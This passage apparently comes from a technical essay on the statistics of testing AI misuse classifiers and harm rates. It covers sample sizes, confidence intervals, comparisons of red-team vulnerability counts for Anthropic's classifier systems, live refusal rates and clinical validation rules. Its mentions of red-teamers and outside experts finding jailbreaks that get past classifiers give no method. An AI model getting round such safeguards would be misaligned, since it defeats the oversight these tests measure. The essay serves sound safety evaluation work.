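The team has to choose a column before the test. If it plans on 299 events, sees one miss and then collects another 174, it has given itself two chances to pass, so the confidence is below 95%.

The classifier also has to be much better than the minimum to have a good chance of passing. With a true recall of 99.5%, it would catch all 299 events only 22% of the time. Even with a true recall of 99.9%, it would fail about one test in four.

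Kaur applies the same arithmetic to the rate at which a language model produces harmful outputs. If 299 independent prompts produce no harmful output, the rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 prompts, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes 29,956. AdvBench has 520 prompts, so a model that answers all of them safely could still have a rate of 0.57%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass such a test 59% of the time.

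Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a team thinks a classifier's miss rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. A test of 120 independent events without a miss is 0.55 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one:

$$\left(\frac{1-0.01}{1-0.005}\right)^{120} \approx 0.55.$$

The probability that the miss rate is 1% therefore falls only from 50% to about 35%, despite the perfect score. By the same reasoning, a single failure in a large test can be evidence that the failure rate is low. A model with a harmful-output rate of 1% would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts. If it produces only one, then by Kaur's formula the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate fall by a factor of about seven.

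### The false positive rate

The same intervals apply to the false positive rate, but the precision of the estimate depends mostly on the number of false positives rather than the number of benign items. When the rate is low, its 95% margin of error, as a fraction of the rate, is about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$, where $x$ is the number of false positives. Estimating the rate to within 20% of its true value therefore takes about 96 false positives. If the true rate is 0.05%, a test needs about 190,000 benign items to produce that many.

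The running example has 200 false positives among 200,000 benign exchanges, a rate of 0.1%. The Wilson interval for that rate is 0.087% to 0.115%, or about 14% of the rate in either direction. With 20,000 benign exchanges, the test would have about 20 false positives and a margin of 44%.

A team that only wants to show that the false alarm rate is low can use the rule of three. In *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning*, Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) calculated 95% upper limits on this rate for published detectors of network attacks. One detector raised 2 false alarms on 442 benign items, a rate of 0.45% with an upper limit of 1.4%. Another raised 12 on 6,000, a rate of 0.20% with an upper limit of 0.32%. These limits assume that the items are independent and that the detector was fixed before the test. The developers of the first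 detector had made adjustments after looking at the test results, so Fernández-Barrios and colleagues treat its limit as purely hypothetical.

False positives can cluster, just as events do. One chemistry teacher who uses a chatbot every day might cause dozens. If the running example's 200 false positives came from only 20 users, the true margin could be close to 44% instead of 14%. Developers should also report how many users the false positives came from.

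### From two intervals to a range for precision

Precision depends on both recall and the false positive rate, so its range should include the uncertainty in both. A simple method is to combine the lower limit for recall with the upper limit for the false positive rate, and then the reverse. For the running example, with 1 exchange in 10,000 being misuse and the recall interval based on 60 effective events:

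| | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavorable limits | 80% | 0.115% | 6.5% |
| Estimates | 90% | 0.100% | 8.3% |
| Favorable limits | 95% | 0.087% | 9.9% |

This range is cautious, because precision would reach either end only if the errors in both estimates pushed it the same way. Most of the range's width comes from uncertainty in the false positive rate. If recall were known to be exactly 90%, precision would still range from about 7% to 9%. An error in the assumed base rate can change precision far more than an error in either estimate.

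Tuzhykov calculates the unfavorable end of this range for Tuteliq Detect. For English messages about payment fraud, the service caught 84.9% of the harmful cases and flagged none of the harmless ones, so its estimated precision is 100% at any base rate. But the test had fewer than 120 harmless English messages in each category, and the upper limit for the false positive rate is 3.2%. The lower limit for recall is 77.4%. With these limits, precision could be as low as 19.5% if 1% of messages are harmful. If 1 in 10,000 is harmful, it could be as low as 0.24%, so the test is too small to show whether the service's flags would be all correct or almost all wrong.

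The harmless messages were deliberately similar to harmful ones, so the false positive rate may be lower on ordinary traffic. Tuzhykov's intervals treat the cases as independent, although many came from shared generation requests or were edited versions of one another. Tuzhykov acknowledges that the intervals may be too narrow. A company engaged by the vendor commissioned and paid for the study, but the vendor had no editorial control.

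### Comparing two classifiers on the same events

When two classifiers score the same events, those that both catch or both miss provide no evidence about which is better. Only the disagreements do. Suppose a team tests an old and a new classifier on 120 independent events:

| | New classifier catches | New classifier misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier catches | 98 | 4 |
| Old classifier misses | 10 | 8 |

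Recall is 85% for the old classifier and 90% for the new one. If they were equally good, each of the 14 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4, in either direction, is

$$p = 2 \times \frac{1001 + 364 + 91 + 14 + 1}{2^{14}} \approx 0.18,$$

where the five terms count the ways to get 10, 11, 12, 13 or 14 disagreements in favor of one classifier. This is the exact McNemar test. A difference of five percentage points on 120 events could therefore easily be chance. With 14 disagreements, the split would have to be at least 12 to 2 to bring $p$ below 0.05. With five or fewer, no split is uneven enough.

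Testing both classifiers on the same events usually reduces the number needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between recalls of 90% and 95%, a team would need about 430 events in each of two separate test sets. If both classifiers score the same events and disagree on 9% of them, about 280 events are enough.

Comparing two systems takes much more data than showing that one meets a fixed threshold. Kaur calculates that detecting a drop in the harmful-output rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,700 prompts per model when the two sets of results are unpaired. That is about 12 times the 299 prompts needed to show that one model's rate is below 1%.

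Disagreements from the same account are not independent. If the 14 disagreements came from only six accounts, and the new classifier did better on four accounts and the old one on two, counting each account as one disagreement would give a $p$ of 0.69.

Two runs of the same classifier can also disagree. Tuzhykov sent 2,332 messages through the same version of Tuteliq Detect three times, and 3.2% of them got a different decision in at least one run. Between the second and third runs, 18 harmful messages lost their flag and 22 gained one. A later run used the next release and also told the service what kind of conversation most of the messages came from. In that run, 16 harmful messages lost their flag and 61 gained one, a split far too uneven to be chance. Developers who test a hosted classifier should first run the old version twice to see how many disagreements to expect from repetition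 alone. They should not count each run as a new test, because repeated runs don't add events.

To use the McNemar test, readers need to know which items each classifier got wrong. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues reconstructed results for several detectors that had each scored 11,332 attacks. One missed 716 and another missed 685, but the individual predictions are not available, and the two may not have scored the same attacks, even though the totals match. Even if the attacks were the same and independent, $p$ could be anywhere from almost zero, if the first detector missed everything the second missed plus 31 more, to about 0.4, if they had no misses in common. Publishing each item's number and each classifier's decision would let readers check that the attacks match and run the test, without revealing any of the text.

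### Anthropic's red-team counts

Cunningham and colleagues compared four classifier systems by how often paid red-teamers found a serious weakness. They counted a strategy as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. They report the numbers of vulnerabilities and queries, but no confidence intervals. The exact intervals below use the Poisson distribution, which gives the same result as Clopper–Pearson for events this rare.

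| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |
| Production system with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and reply together, is substantially more robust than the older pair. Its rate is less than half as high, but this rests on two vulnerabilities. If the two systems were equally robust, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have a 226/921, or 24.5%, chance of being in the exchange classifier. The probability that it would have two or fewer is

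$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{15}{k}(0.245)^k(0.755)^{15-k} \approx 0.25.$$

A difference this large in the expected direction would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates is also very wide, with the older system's rate anywhere from about half to 19 times the exchange classifier's. If the measured rates are correct, a one-sided test would need about 1.7 million queries per system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The production system's single vulnerability isn't conclusive either, because the same calculation comparing it with the oldest system gives a probability of 0.15.

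All these calculations understate the uncertainty because they treat queries as independent. If each campaign counts as one trial, as Kaur recommends, the sample size is closer to the number of separate attempts by different people than to 695,000.

The number of queries also depends on a filter. Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users whose refusal rate was above 5%, to exclude people who were using the program for other purposes. The filter is sensible, but it makes the denominator depend on the classifier's own behavior. A system that refuses less often would tend to have fewer users above 5%, so fewer of its queries would count and its vulnerability rate would look higher.

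The tests also differed between systems. The older classifiers protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference, because earlier work found that robustness depends mostly on the classifier. For the last two systems, they also raised the maximum reward, gave red-teamers example questions and replaced four of the eight target questions. These changes probably made the later tests harder to pass, so the improvement could be larger than the difference in rates, but we can't tell from the counts alone.

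The results also depend on the attackers' skill and tools. In the bounty program for the two-stage system, no participant found a single strategy that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the program found one using automated tools and considerable effort.

Kaur's framework suggests a way to get more information from a small number of campaigns. Suppose a red team would break a weak system 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time. If one campaign fails to break the system, the system becomes nine times less likely to be the weak one, relative to the strong one. If harmful outputs occur at a rate of 0.1% in the weak system and 0.05% in the strong one, a tester would need about 4,400 fixed prompts, none producing a harmful output, to get the same evidence. The 90% and 10% figures are invented, and a company would have to measure the real ones. It could measure the first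 by having similar red-teamers attack a deliberately weakened classifier. The second is harder to measure because it requires a system already known to be strong.

### What a refusal rate on live traffic establishes

Cunningham and colleagues also ran the production system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 without letting it block anything. It flagged 0.05% of queries. They call this the refusal rate, since the system would have refused those queries in normal use. It combines correct flags and false alarms. With $\pi$ for the base rate, $R$ for recall and $F$ for the false positive rate, the refusal rate is

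$$A = \pi R + (1-\pi)F.$$

The false positive rate $F$ is at most $A/(1-\pi)$, which it would reach if every flag were a false alarm. When misuse is rare, this limit is almost exactly 0.05%. The refusal rate is therefore a useful upper bound on $F$, and the company can calculate it without labelling anything. It also comes from real users, so the company doesn't have to guess which benign prompts to test.

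But the refusal rate doesn't measure recall. If 1 query in 10,000 is misuse, a refusal rate of 0.05% is consistent with a recall of 0% and a false positive rate of 0.05%, or with a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of 0.04%. The earlier version of the system refused 0.38% of live traffic, and its developers could have lowered that to 0.05% just by raising the threshold, but the system would then have missed more misuse. The lower refusal rate is meaningful only with evidence that recall didn't fall, and the main evidence is the red-team counts above.

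Once a company knows the refusal rate, it can calculate precision as $\pi R/A$. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a recall of 90%, 18% of the flags would be correct.

Refusal rates on public datasets are a poor substitute for rates on live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their first two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On live traffic, the same systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%.

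### Counts and intervals in system cards

AI companies publish safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. Kaur examined nine public disclosures about frontier models and found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the disclosures reported how strongly the trials were correlated. Readers can't calculate a confidence interval from a percentage alone. With the counts from the Claude 2 card discussed earlier, 4 harmful cases among 328 prompts, the exact 95% confidence interval is 0.33% to 3.09%.

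Some system cards report a margin. In Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% (± 0.29%) of requests that violated the company's policy. If the responses were independent and the margin is a 95% interval, it implies about 5,600 responses, 69 of them harmful. If it is one standard error, it implies about 1,500 responses, 18 of them harmful. Reporting the counts would remove the ambiguity.

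The number of cases can determine whether a difference between two models' rates could plausibly be chance. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's results, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05%. With about 2,000 independent requests per model, these rates would mean roughly five refusals against one, a difference that could easily be chance ($p$ about 0.2). With 10,000 each, they would mean 23 against 5, which is very unlikely to be chance ($p$ about 0.001).

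Companies also summarize results in words, and readers need the underlying counts to judge how strong the evidence is. In its July 2026 summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes "high harmless response rates" and over-refusal rates among the lowest of any recent model. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol. On September 9, 2026, OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

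Even when the denominator is known, readers may not be able to recover the number of cases caught. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi discusses an OpenAI classifier whose catch rate dropped to 69% when the company expanded the test to 63 borderline incidents. If those 63 incidents are the denominator and are independent, the Wilson interval is about 57% to 79%. However, 43 of 63 rounds to 68% and 44 of 63 rounds to 70%, so no whole number of catches rounds to 69%. Either someone rounded the figure down or the denominator is different, and a published count would have shown which.

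### Results based on very few cases

Some results depend on even fewer cases than recall does. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, studied how confident three prompt-injection detectors were, on average, that the attacks they missed were harmless. This average uses only the misses, so a detector that misses 4 of 400 attacks supplies four values. Biswas reports neither the average nor its interval when there are fewer than ten misses.

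The same rule would make sense for a misuse classifier whenever developers describe its misses, for example by giving the share in a foreign language. The running example has 12 misses, just enough to meet the minimum. But if they came from four accounts, a statement about "typical" misses would describe only four users. It would be better to apply the minimum to the number of accounts rather than the number of misses.

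Any minimum for reporting recall should apply to the number of events rather than the number of misses, since a test with 299 events and no misses is strong evidence of high recall. For a category with fewer than ten events, counts are clearer than a percentage, which suggests more precision than the data support. For example, a classifier that caught 7 of 8 weapons requests has a measured recall of 87.5%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 53% to 98%.

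Small categories can reveal large problems, so it is better to publish their counts than to leave them out. Language models from two families wrote most of Tuzhykov's test, but a model from another family wrote 28 of the harmful messages. Tuteliq Detect flagged 19 of those 28, a recall of 68% (interval 49% to 82%), compared with 94% and 90% on messages from the two main families. The interval is wide, but its upper limit is below both of those figures, which is reason enough to collect more messages from other sources.

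## Whether clinical sample-size rules transfer to harmful-output detection

Many researchers use a fixed number of events, such as ten events per variable for training a model or 100 events for testing one, instead of calculating how many a test needs for a chosen margin of error, as in the last two sections. These rules come from clinical research, and none of the studies behind them tested misuse classifiers, so whether they transfer depends on which of their assumptions misuse data satisfy.

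### Ten events per variable

Events per variable is the number of events divided by the number of predictors, which should include every predictor the developers try, even those they drop. The usual source for the rule of ten events per variable is *A simulation study of the number of events per variable* by Peduzzi and colleagues (1996). They started from a heart trial with 673 patients, 252 deaths and seven predictors, or 36 events per variable. They then tested how the ratio affected logistic regression by generating 500 samples at each of six ratios between 2 and 25. For flexible methods such as random forests and neural networks, van der Ploeg and colleagues (2014) put the requirement at 200 or more events per variable.

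Later simulation studies disagree about whether ten events per variable is the right minimum. In *Relaxing the rule of ten events per variable* (2007), Vittinghoff and McCulloch found many circumstances in which fewer than ten were enough. *Performance of logistic regression modeling* reports that logistic regression can be unreliable even with more than ten. In *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* (2016), van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues point out that only one of three earlier simulation studies supported a minimum of ten. In *Sample size for binary logistic prediction models* (2018), van Smeden, Moons and colleagues found that events per variable had no strong relation to a model's performance on new data. They recommend using the number of predictors, the total sample size and the share of people with the event instead.

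The number of events needed per predictor parameter also differs greatly between specific models. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2019), in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, calculated that a model of recurrent blood clots needed at least 23. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* reports the same kind of calculation, done with software, which gave about 8 for a model that diagnoses a clot in a deep vein.

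A study can meet the rule of ten events per predictor and still be too small. *Nutritional risk and cancer pain as determinants of radiotherapy-induced severe lymphocytopenia* had 41 events and three predictors, or 13.7 events per predictor, but the tailored calculation required 50 events. Both figures may be too lenient because they are based only on the predictors in the final model.

### 100 events, ideally 200

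The rule of at least 100 events and 100 non-events for external validation comes from Vergouwe and colleagues (2005). Pavlou and colleagues explain that this number was chosen to give a study an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a model's performance and a chosen value, such as a difference of 0.1 in AUC.

Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, asked how many events are needed for an accurate estimate. They used the records of over two million British patients and six published models that predict heart disease or diabetes. For each model, they drew 10,000 samples at each of twelve sizes, from 5 to 1,000 events. With 50 events, the average AUC was already within 0.1% of the true value, but it took nearly 200 events for the 95% confidence intervals to contain the true AUC about 95% of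 the time. They recommended at least 100 events and preferably 200.

They were responding to studies with far fewer events. One had eight deaths and reported an AUC of 0.95 (interval 0.91 to 0.99). Another had a single event and reported an AUC of 1.00 (interval 1.00 to 1.00). The 2014 CHARMS checklist for reviewers, *Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies*, already mentioned both rules, ten events per variable for training and 100 events for validation, but added that sample sizes for validation are not well established.

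Even 200 events can be too few to measure calibration precisely. *External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021) simulated tests of a model for deep vein clots. With 100 events, the interval for the AUC was 0.09 wide on average, which is fairly precise. The interval for the calibration slope, which should be 1, was 0.46 wide with 100 events and 0.33 with 200. Narrowing that interval to 0.2 required 531 events, while an AUC interval 0.1 wide required only 85.

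### A separate calculation for each measure

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed numbers with a calculation. Researchers choose how wide a confidence interval they can accept for each performance measure, calculate the sample size each measure needs, and use the largest. They have to guess the share of people with the event, the AUC and the distribution of the model's predictions, usually from earlier studies of the same model.

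One example is a model that predicts whether patients in hospital with covid-19 will get worse, which happens to 43% of them. Estimating the AUC with an interval 0.1 wide takes 149 events, estimating the ratio of observed to expected events takes 182, and estimating the calibration slope with an interval 0.3 wide takes 408. The study must meet all three targets, so it needs 408 events, or 949 patients. For a slope interval 0.2 wide, it would need 918 events.

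Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025) added formulas for recall, precision, the F1 score and other measures at a fixed threshold in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*. For the covid-19 model with a threshold of 0.3, estimating recall with an interval 0.1 wide requires 178 events, and estimating precision with the same width requires 249. They recommend these calculations in addition to those for discrimination and calibration. *From Test Performance to Risk-Based Effect Sizes* (2026) also bases study planning on precision and on the share of unflagged items that are truly negative, and plots how the required sample size changes with the base rate.

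### Net benefit and decision thresholds

Riley and colleagues also include net benefit, which measures whether acting on a model's flags does more good than harm. Let $p_t$ be the lowest probability of misuse at which a company would want to act. With $\pi$ for the base rate, $R$ for recall and $F$ for the false positive rate, net benefit is

$$\text{NB} = \pi R - (1-\pi)F\,\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}.$$

The fraction $p_t/(1-p_t)$ is the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed event. A company that would act once the probability reaches 1% considers one missed event as bad as 99 false alarms.

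In a million deployed exchanges, the running example's classifier catches 90 events and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Doing nothing has a net benefit of zero, so flagging is better only if one missed event is worse than about 11 false alarms (1,000/90). Equivalently, $p_t$ must be below the classifier's precision of 8.3%.

A company could also flag everything, which would catch the remaining 10 events but add about 999,000 false alarms. That makes sense only if a missed event is worse than about 100,000 false alarms. The classifier is the best of the three options if a missed event is as bad as somewhere between 11 and 100,000 false alarms.

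The break-even point is as uncertain as precision. It lies between 9 and 14 false alarms for the range of precision given in the previous section. It falls to about 1 if misuse is ten times as common as assumed and rises to about 110 if misuse is a tenth as common.

The break-even point has to be compared with how bad a particular action is when the flag is wrong. Suppose a company considers a missed event as bad as 1,000 unnecessary five-minute reviews, but only as bad as five wrongly closed accounts. It should then send this classifier's flags to reviewers but not let it close accounts automatically.

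Net benefit can also help choose between thresholds. Suppose a stricter threshold catches 80 events with 400 false alarms. The original threshold catches 10 more events but produces 600 more false alarms, or 60 for each extra event. A company that considers a missed event as bad as 30 false alarms should therefore choose the stricter threshold, even though the original threshold also has a positive net benefit.

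In medicine, $p_t$ is usually also the cutoff for the model's predicted risk. This works only if the predictions are well calibrated, which the raw scores of misuse classifiers often aren't. A company can still choose $p_t$ from its costs, but it then has to find the score at which a fraction $p_t$ of real traffic is misuse. Whittle and colleagues recommend considering a range of thresholds, because the right one depends on the context and a cutoff chosen from one dataset may not suit another.

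The net benefit formula gives every missed event the same weight and assumes that a flag prevents the harm. A company can calculate net benefit separately for fraud and weapons requests, since the harms differ in severity. If blocked users often succeed on a second attempt, the formula overstates the benefit of each flag.

### The same calculation for a misuse classifier

The table applies the widths from the covid-19 example to the running example, assuming independent events, good calibration and an AUC of 0.95. In the covid-19 column, recall and net benefit each have two figures, for thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3. Net benefit is standardized (divided by the base rate).

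| Measure | Width of 95% interval | Events, covid-19 model | Events, running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.1 | 149 | 36 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 408 | about 32 |
| Observed/expected ratio | 0.22 | 182 | 318 |
| Recall | 0.1 | 19 or 178 | 138 |
| Standardized net benefit | 0.2 | 16 or 175 | 39 if $p_t$ is 1%, 354 if it is 8% |

The calibration slope needs the most events for the covid-19 model and the fewest for the misuse classifier. Pavlou and colleagues give an approximate formula for the variance of the slope when its true value is 1:

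$$\text{Var}(\hat\beta) \approx \frac{1}{2n\pi(1-\pi)z^2} + \frac{2}{n},$$

where $n$ is the total number of items and $z$ is the point on the standard normal curve with a share of the curve equal to the AUC below it. For the covid-19 model, the formula gives about 420 events, close to the 408 that Riley and colleagues calculated. For a rare event and an AUC of 0.95, it gives about 32. A classifier with a high AUC spreads its scores widely, and it is easier to measure a slope over a wide range.

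The figure of 32 is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that scores follow normal curves. In simulations with an AUC of 0.9, the formula underestimated the number of events needed by up to 40%. Correcting for a 40% underestimate would raise the figure to about 53, still far below 408. Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, expected the calibration slope to require the largest sample in most studies. It did for a model of heart valve failure, a fairly rare event at 1.8%, where the slope required 177 events and net benefit required 116. The same probably won't hold for misuse classifiers with a high AUC.

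Estimating net benefit takes about nine times as many events when $p_t$ is close to the break-even point of 8.3%. The benefit of the flags and the harm of the false alarms nearly cancel there, so a small error in either can change which is larger. A company that considers a missed event far worse than 11 false alarms needs much less data to justify using the classifier.

The AUC formula that Riley and colleagues use needs care when events are very rare, because it gives the same answer whether 1% or 99% of items are events. For the running example, it gives about 20 events, compared with 36 from Hanley and McNeil's formula, which counts events and benign items separately.

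### Which assumptions hold

| Assumption behind the clinical rules | For misuse classifiers |
|---|---|
| Recall has binomial error | Holds |
| Events are independent | Holds after adjustment for clusters |
| The number of variables is known | Fails for most probes and language models |
| The usual margin for AUC is small enough | Holds after adjustment to a narrower margin |
| Calibration matters | Holds only if someone uses scores as probabilities |
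| The population is stable | Fails if attackers adapt |

If a classifier catches 90 of 100 independent events, the uncertainty in its recall is the same whether the events are heart attacks or malware requests. But the usual target widths for confidence intervals can be too wide to be useful when a proportion is very small. Whittle and colleagues suggest an interval no more than 0.1 wide for measures between 0 and 1. For a false positive rate of 0.1%, their formula requires only two benign exchanges. For the running example's precision, it requires about 107,000 exchanges, including 11 events, and the interval would run from about 3% to 13%. For small rates, it makes more sense to set the margin as a fraction of the rate, as in the previous section.

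Their formula also fails when recall is close to 100%. In the covid-19 example with a threshold of 0.1, recall was 98.8%, and the formula required only 19 events for an interval 0.1 wide. A test with 19 events would probably have no misses, and its Wilson interval would then run from 83% to 100%. A Wilson interval 0.1 wide requires about 35 events, even with no misses. Whittle and colleagues report that using the Agresti–Coull interval instead barely changes their sample sizes, but their version of it is about 0.25 wide when a test catches all 19 events.

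The clinical formulas also assume a random sample from the target population. A random sample with 138 misuse events would contain about 1.4 million exchanges. Developers who enrich the test set can use the required number of events for recall and AUC, but not the required total sample size. Enrichment doesn't change the calibration slope if developers sample at random within each class. The observed/expected ratio depends on the mix of misuse events and benign items, so developers have to weight the items to match real traffic.

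Clinical studies usually count each patient once, while one account can contribute many misuse events. With the design effect of 2 assumed earlier, a rule of 100 events requires 200 exchanges. The running example has 120 exchanges, equivalent to only 60 effective events, so it falls short.

Clustering also affects training. In *A simulation study of sample size*, Wynants, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2015) simulated patients from several hospitals. They recommend at least ten events per variable for such data, and up to 50 if researchers also select the variables. The highest correlation they tested within hospitals was 20%, well below the 50% assumed for accounts in the running example, so misuse data could need more events per variable.

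When developers use logistic regression to combine three detectors' scores, the number of variables is clear, and the rule of ten requires 30 events. A probe with 4,000 inputs would need 40,000 events under the rule, but probes can work with far fewer if developers penalize large weights. Ridge regression, which does this, worked with 149 predictors and 46 events in simulations by Minus and colleagues. For a fine-tuned language model with eight billion parameters, the rule would require 80 billion events, which is meaningless because the model learned most of what it uses before fine-tuning.

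*Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) criticizes events-per-variable rules for ignoring penalties, the strength of the predictors and the correlations between them. A more useful check for a probe or language model is to train it on half the events, then three quarters, then all of them. If cross-validated performance is still clearly rising when all the events are used, more events would probably help. The validation rules of 100 and 200 events don't have this problem because they don't depend on the number of variables in the classifier.

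The usual margin of error for the AUC, 0.05, suits the models that clinical researchers study, such as the six in the 2015 study by Collins and colleagues, which had AUCs between 0.76 and 0.81. A model with an AUC of 0.8 ranks 20% of event-benign pairs in the wrong order, and an error of 0.05 changes that share to 15% or 25%. For an AUC of 0.95, the same error changes the share from 5% to anywhere between 0% and 10%. The difference of 0.1 behind the rule of 100 events is even less suitable for classifiers with high AUCs. If the true AUC is 0.89 instead of 0.99, the classifier ranks 11 times as many pairs in the wrong order.

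Developers can instead set the margin of error as a fraction of the share of pairs that the classifier orders wrongly (1 − AUC). By Hanley and McNeil's formula, estimating this share to within a fifth of its value takes about 170 events for an AUC of 0.80, 890 for 0.95 and 4,700 for 0.99. Few companies have that many independent events, so for a very good classifier it is better to focus on recall at the operating threshold.

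Whether calibration matters depends on how the company uses the scores. If it only compares them with a threshold it has checked on real traffic, it can leave out the calibration slope and the observed/expected ratio. Snell and colleagues accept that fewer events may be enough when calibration is less relevant, but they recommend checking it in nearly every clinical study because researchers often undervalue it and it is linked to net benefit. Riley and colleagues add that doctors and patients use the predicted risks to make decisions. A company also relies on the predicted probabilities if its reviewers see a score labelled "90% likely misuse", or if it adds up scores to estimate total misuse.

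Clinical populations change too. For example, Riley and colleagues wanted a new test of the covid-19 model because vaccines had arrived since the last test. But unlike patients, attackers deliberately change their behavior to avoid detection, in this case by rewriting their prompts. A sample-size formula only covers chance error, so adding more events from last month can't correct for attack methods that have appeared since.

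Suppose a classifier's recall is 90% on existing misuse methods and 60% on new ones, and new methods make up a fifth of next month's misuse. Recall next month will then be 84%. A prediction based on 100 independent events from last month will typically be off by 6.7 percentage points. Using 1,000 events only reduces this to 6.1 points, because most of the error comes from the change in methods.

### Rules as a minimum, new calculations or new attacks

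The rule of 100 events is arguably worth keeping as a minimum. Researchers can apply it without guessing the AUC or the distribution of scores, and it would have ruled out the studies with eight events and one event. It is also harder to adjust after the fact. In the covid-19 example, changing the acceptable width for the slope from 0.2 to 0.3 more than halves the required number of events, which gives researchers who are short of data an obvious reason to choose the wider interval.

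Meeting the clinical rule of at least 100 events doesn't guarantee a precise result. Snell and colleagues describe a test of a model for complications of pre-eclampsia, a disorder of pregnancy, in which the interval for the AUC ran from 0.64 to 0.86 despite 185 events. For recall, the rule can be too strict or too lenient, since a test without a miss needs 59 independent events to show a recall of at least 95% and 299 to show at least 99%. A minimum of 100 effective events is reasonable for reporting an AUC, but for recall the minimum should depend on the level of recall being claimed.

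A new calculation makes that possible and gives readers a reason for the sample size. *powerROC* (2025) reports that the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline now requires clinical validation studies to give such a reason. In the running example, a margin of 5 percentage points for recall requires 138 independent events, or about 276 exchanges with a design effect of 2. The developers have 120 exchanges and would need about 156 more. If they can't guess the inputs, they can run a small pilot first, and Riley and colleagues allow researchers to include the pilot data in the final sample.

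Others would distrust a test on past misuse, however many cases it included, because attackers can adapt to the classifier. The calculation with 100 and 1,000 events partly supports this view, since ten times as much old data barely improved the prediction. But developers still need past cases to check that a classifier catches common methods and that a new version isn't worse. Red-team attacks can't replace those cases because they use a different mix of methods.

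It makes sense for most companies to calculate how many events they need for the measures they will use, and to adjust that number for clustering. Once they have roughly 100 to 200 effective events from existing misuse, testing the frozen classifier on new attacks will usually be more informative than collecting more events of the same kind. The exception is a company that has to show very high recall on known methods, such as 99%, which needs a larger number of those events first.
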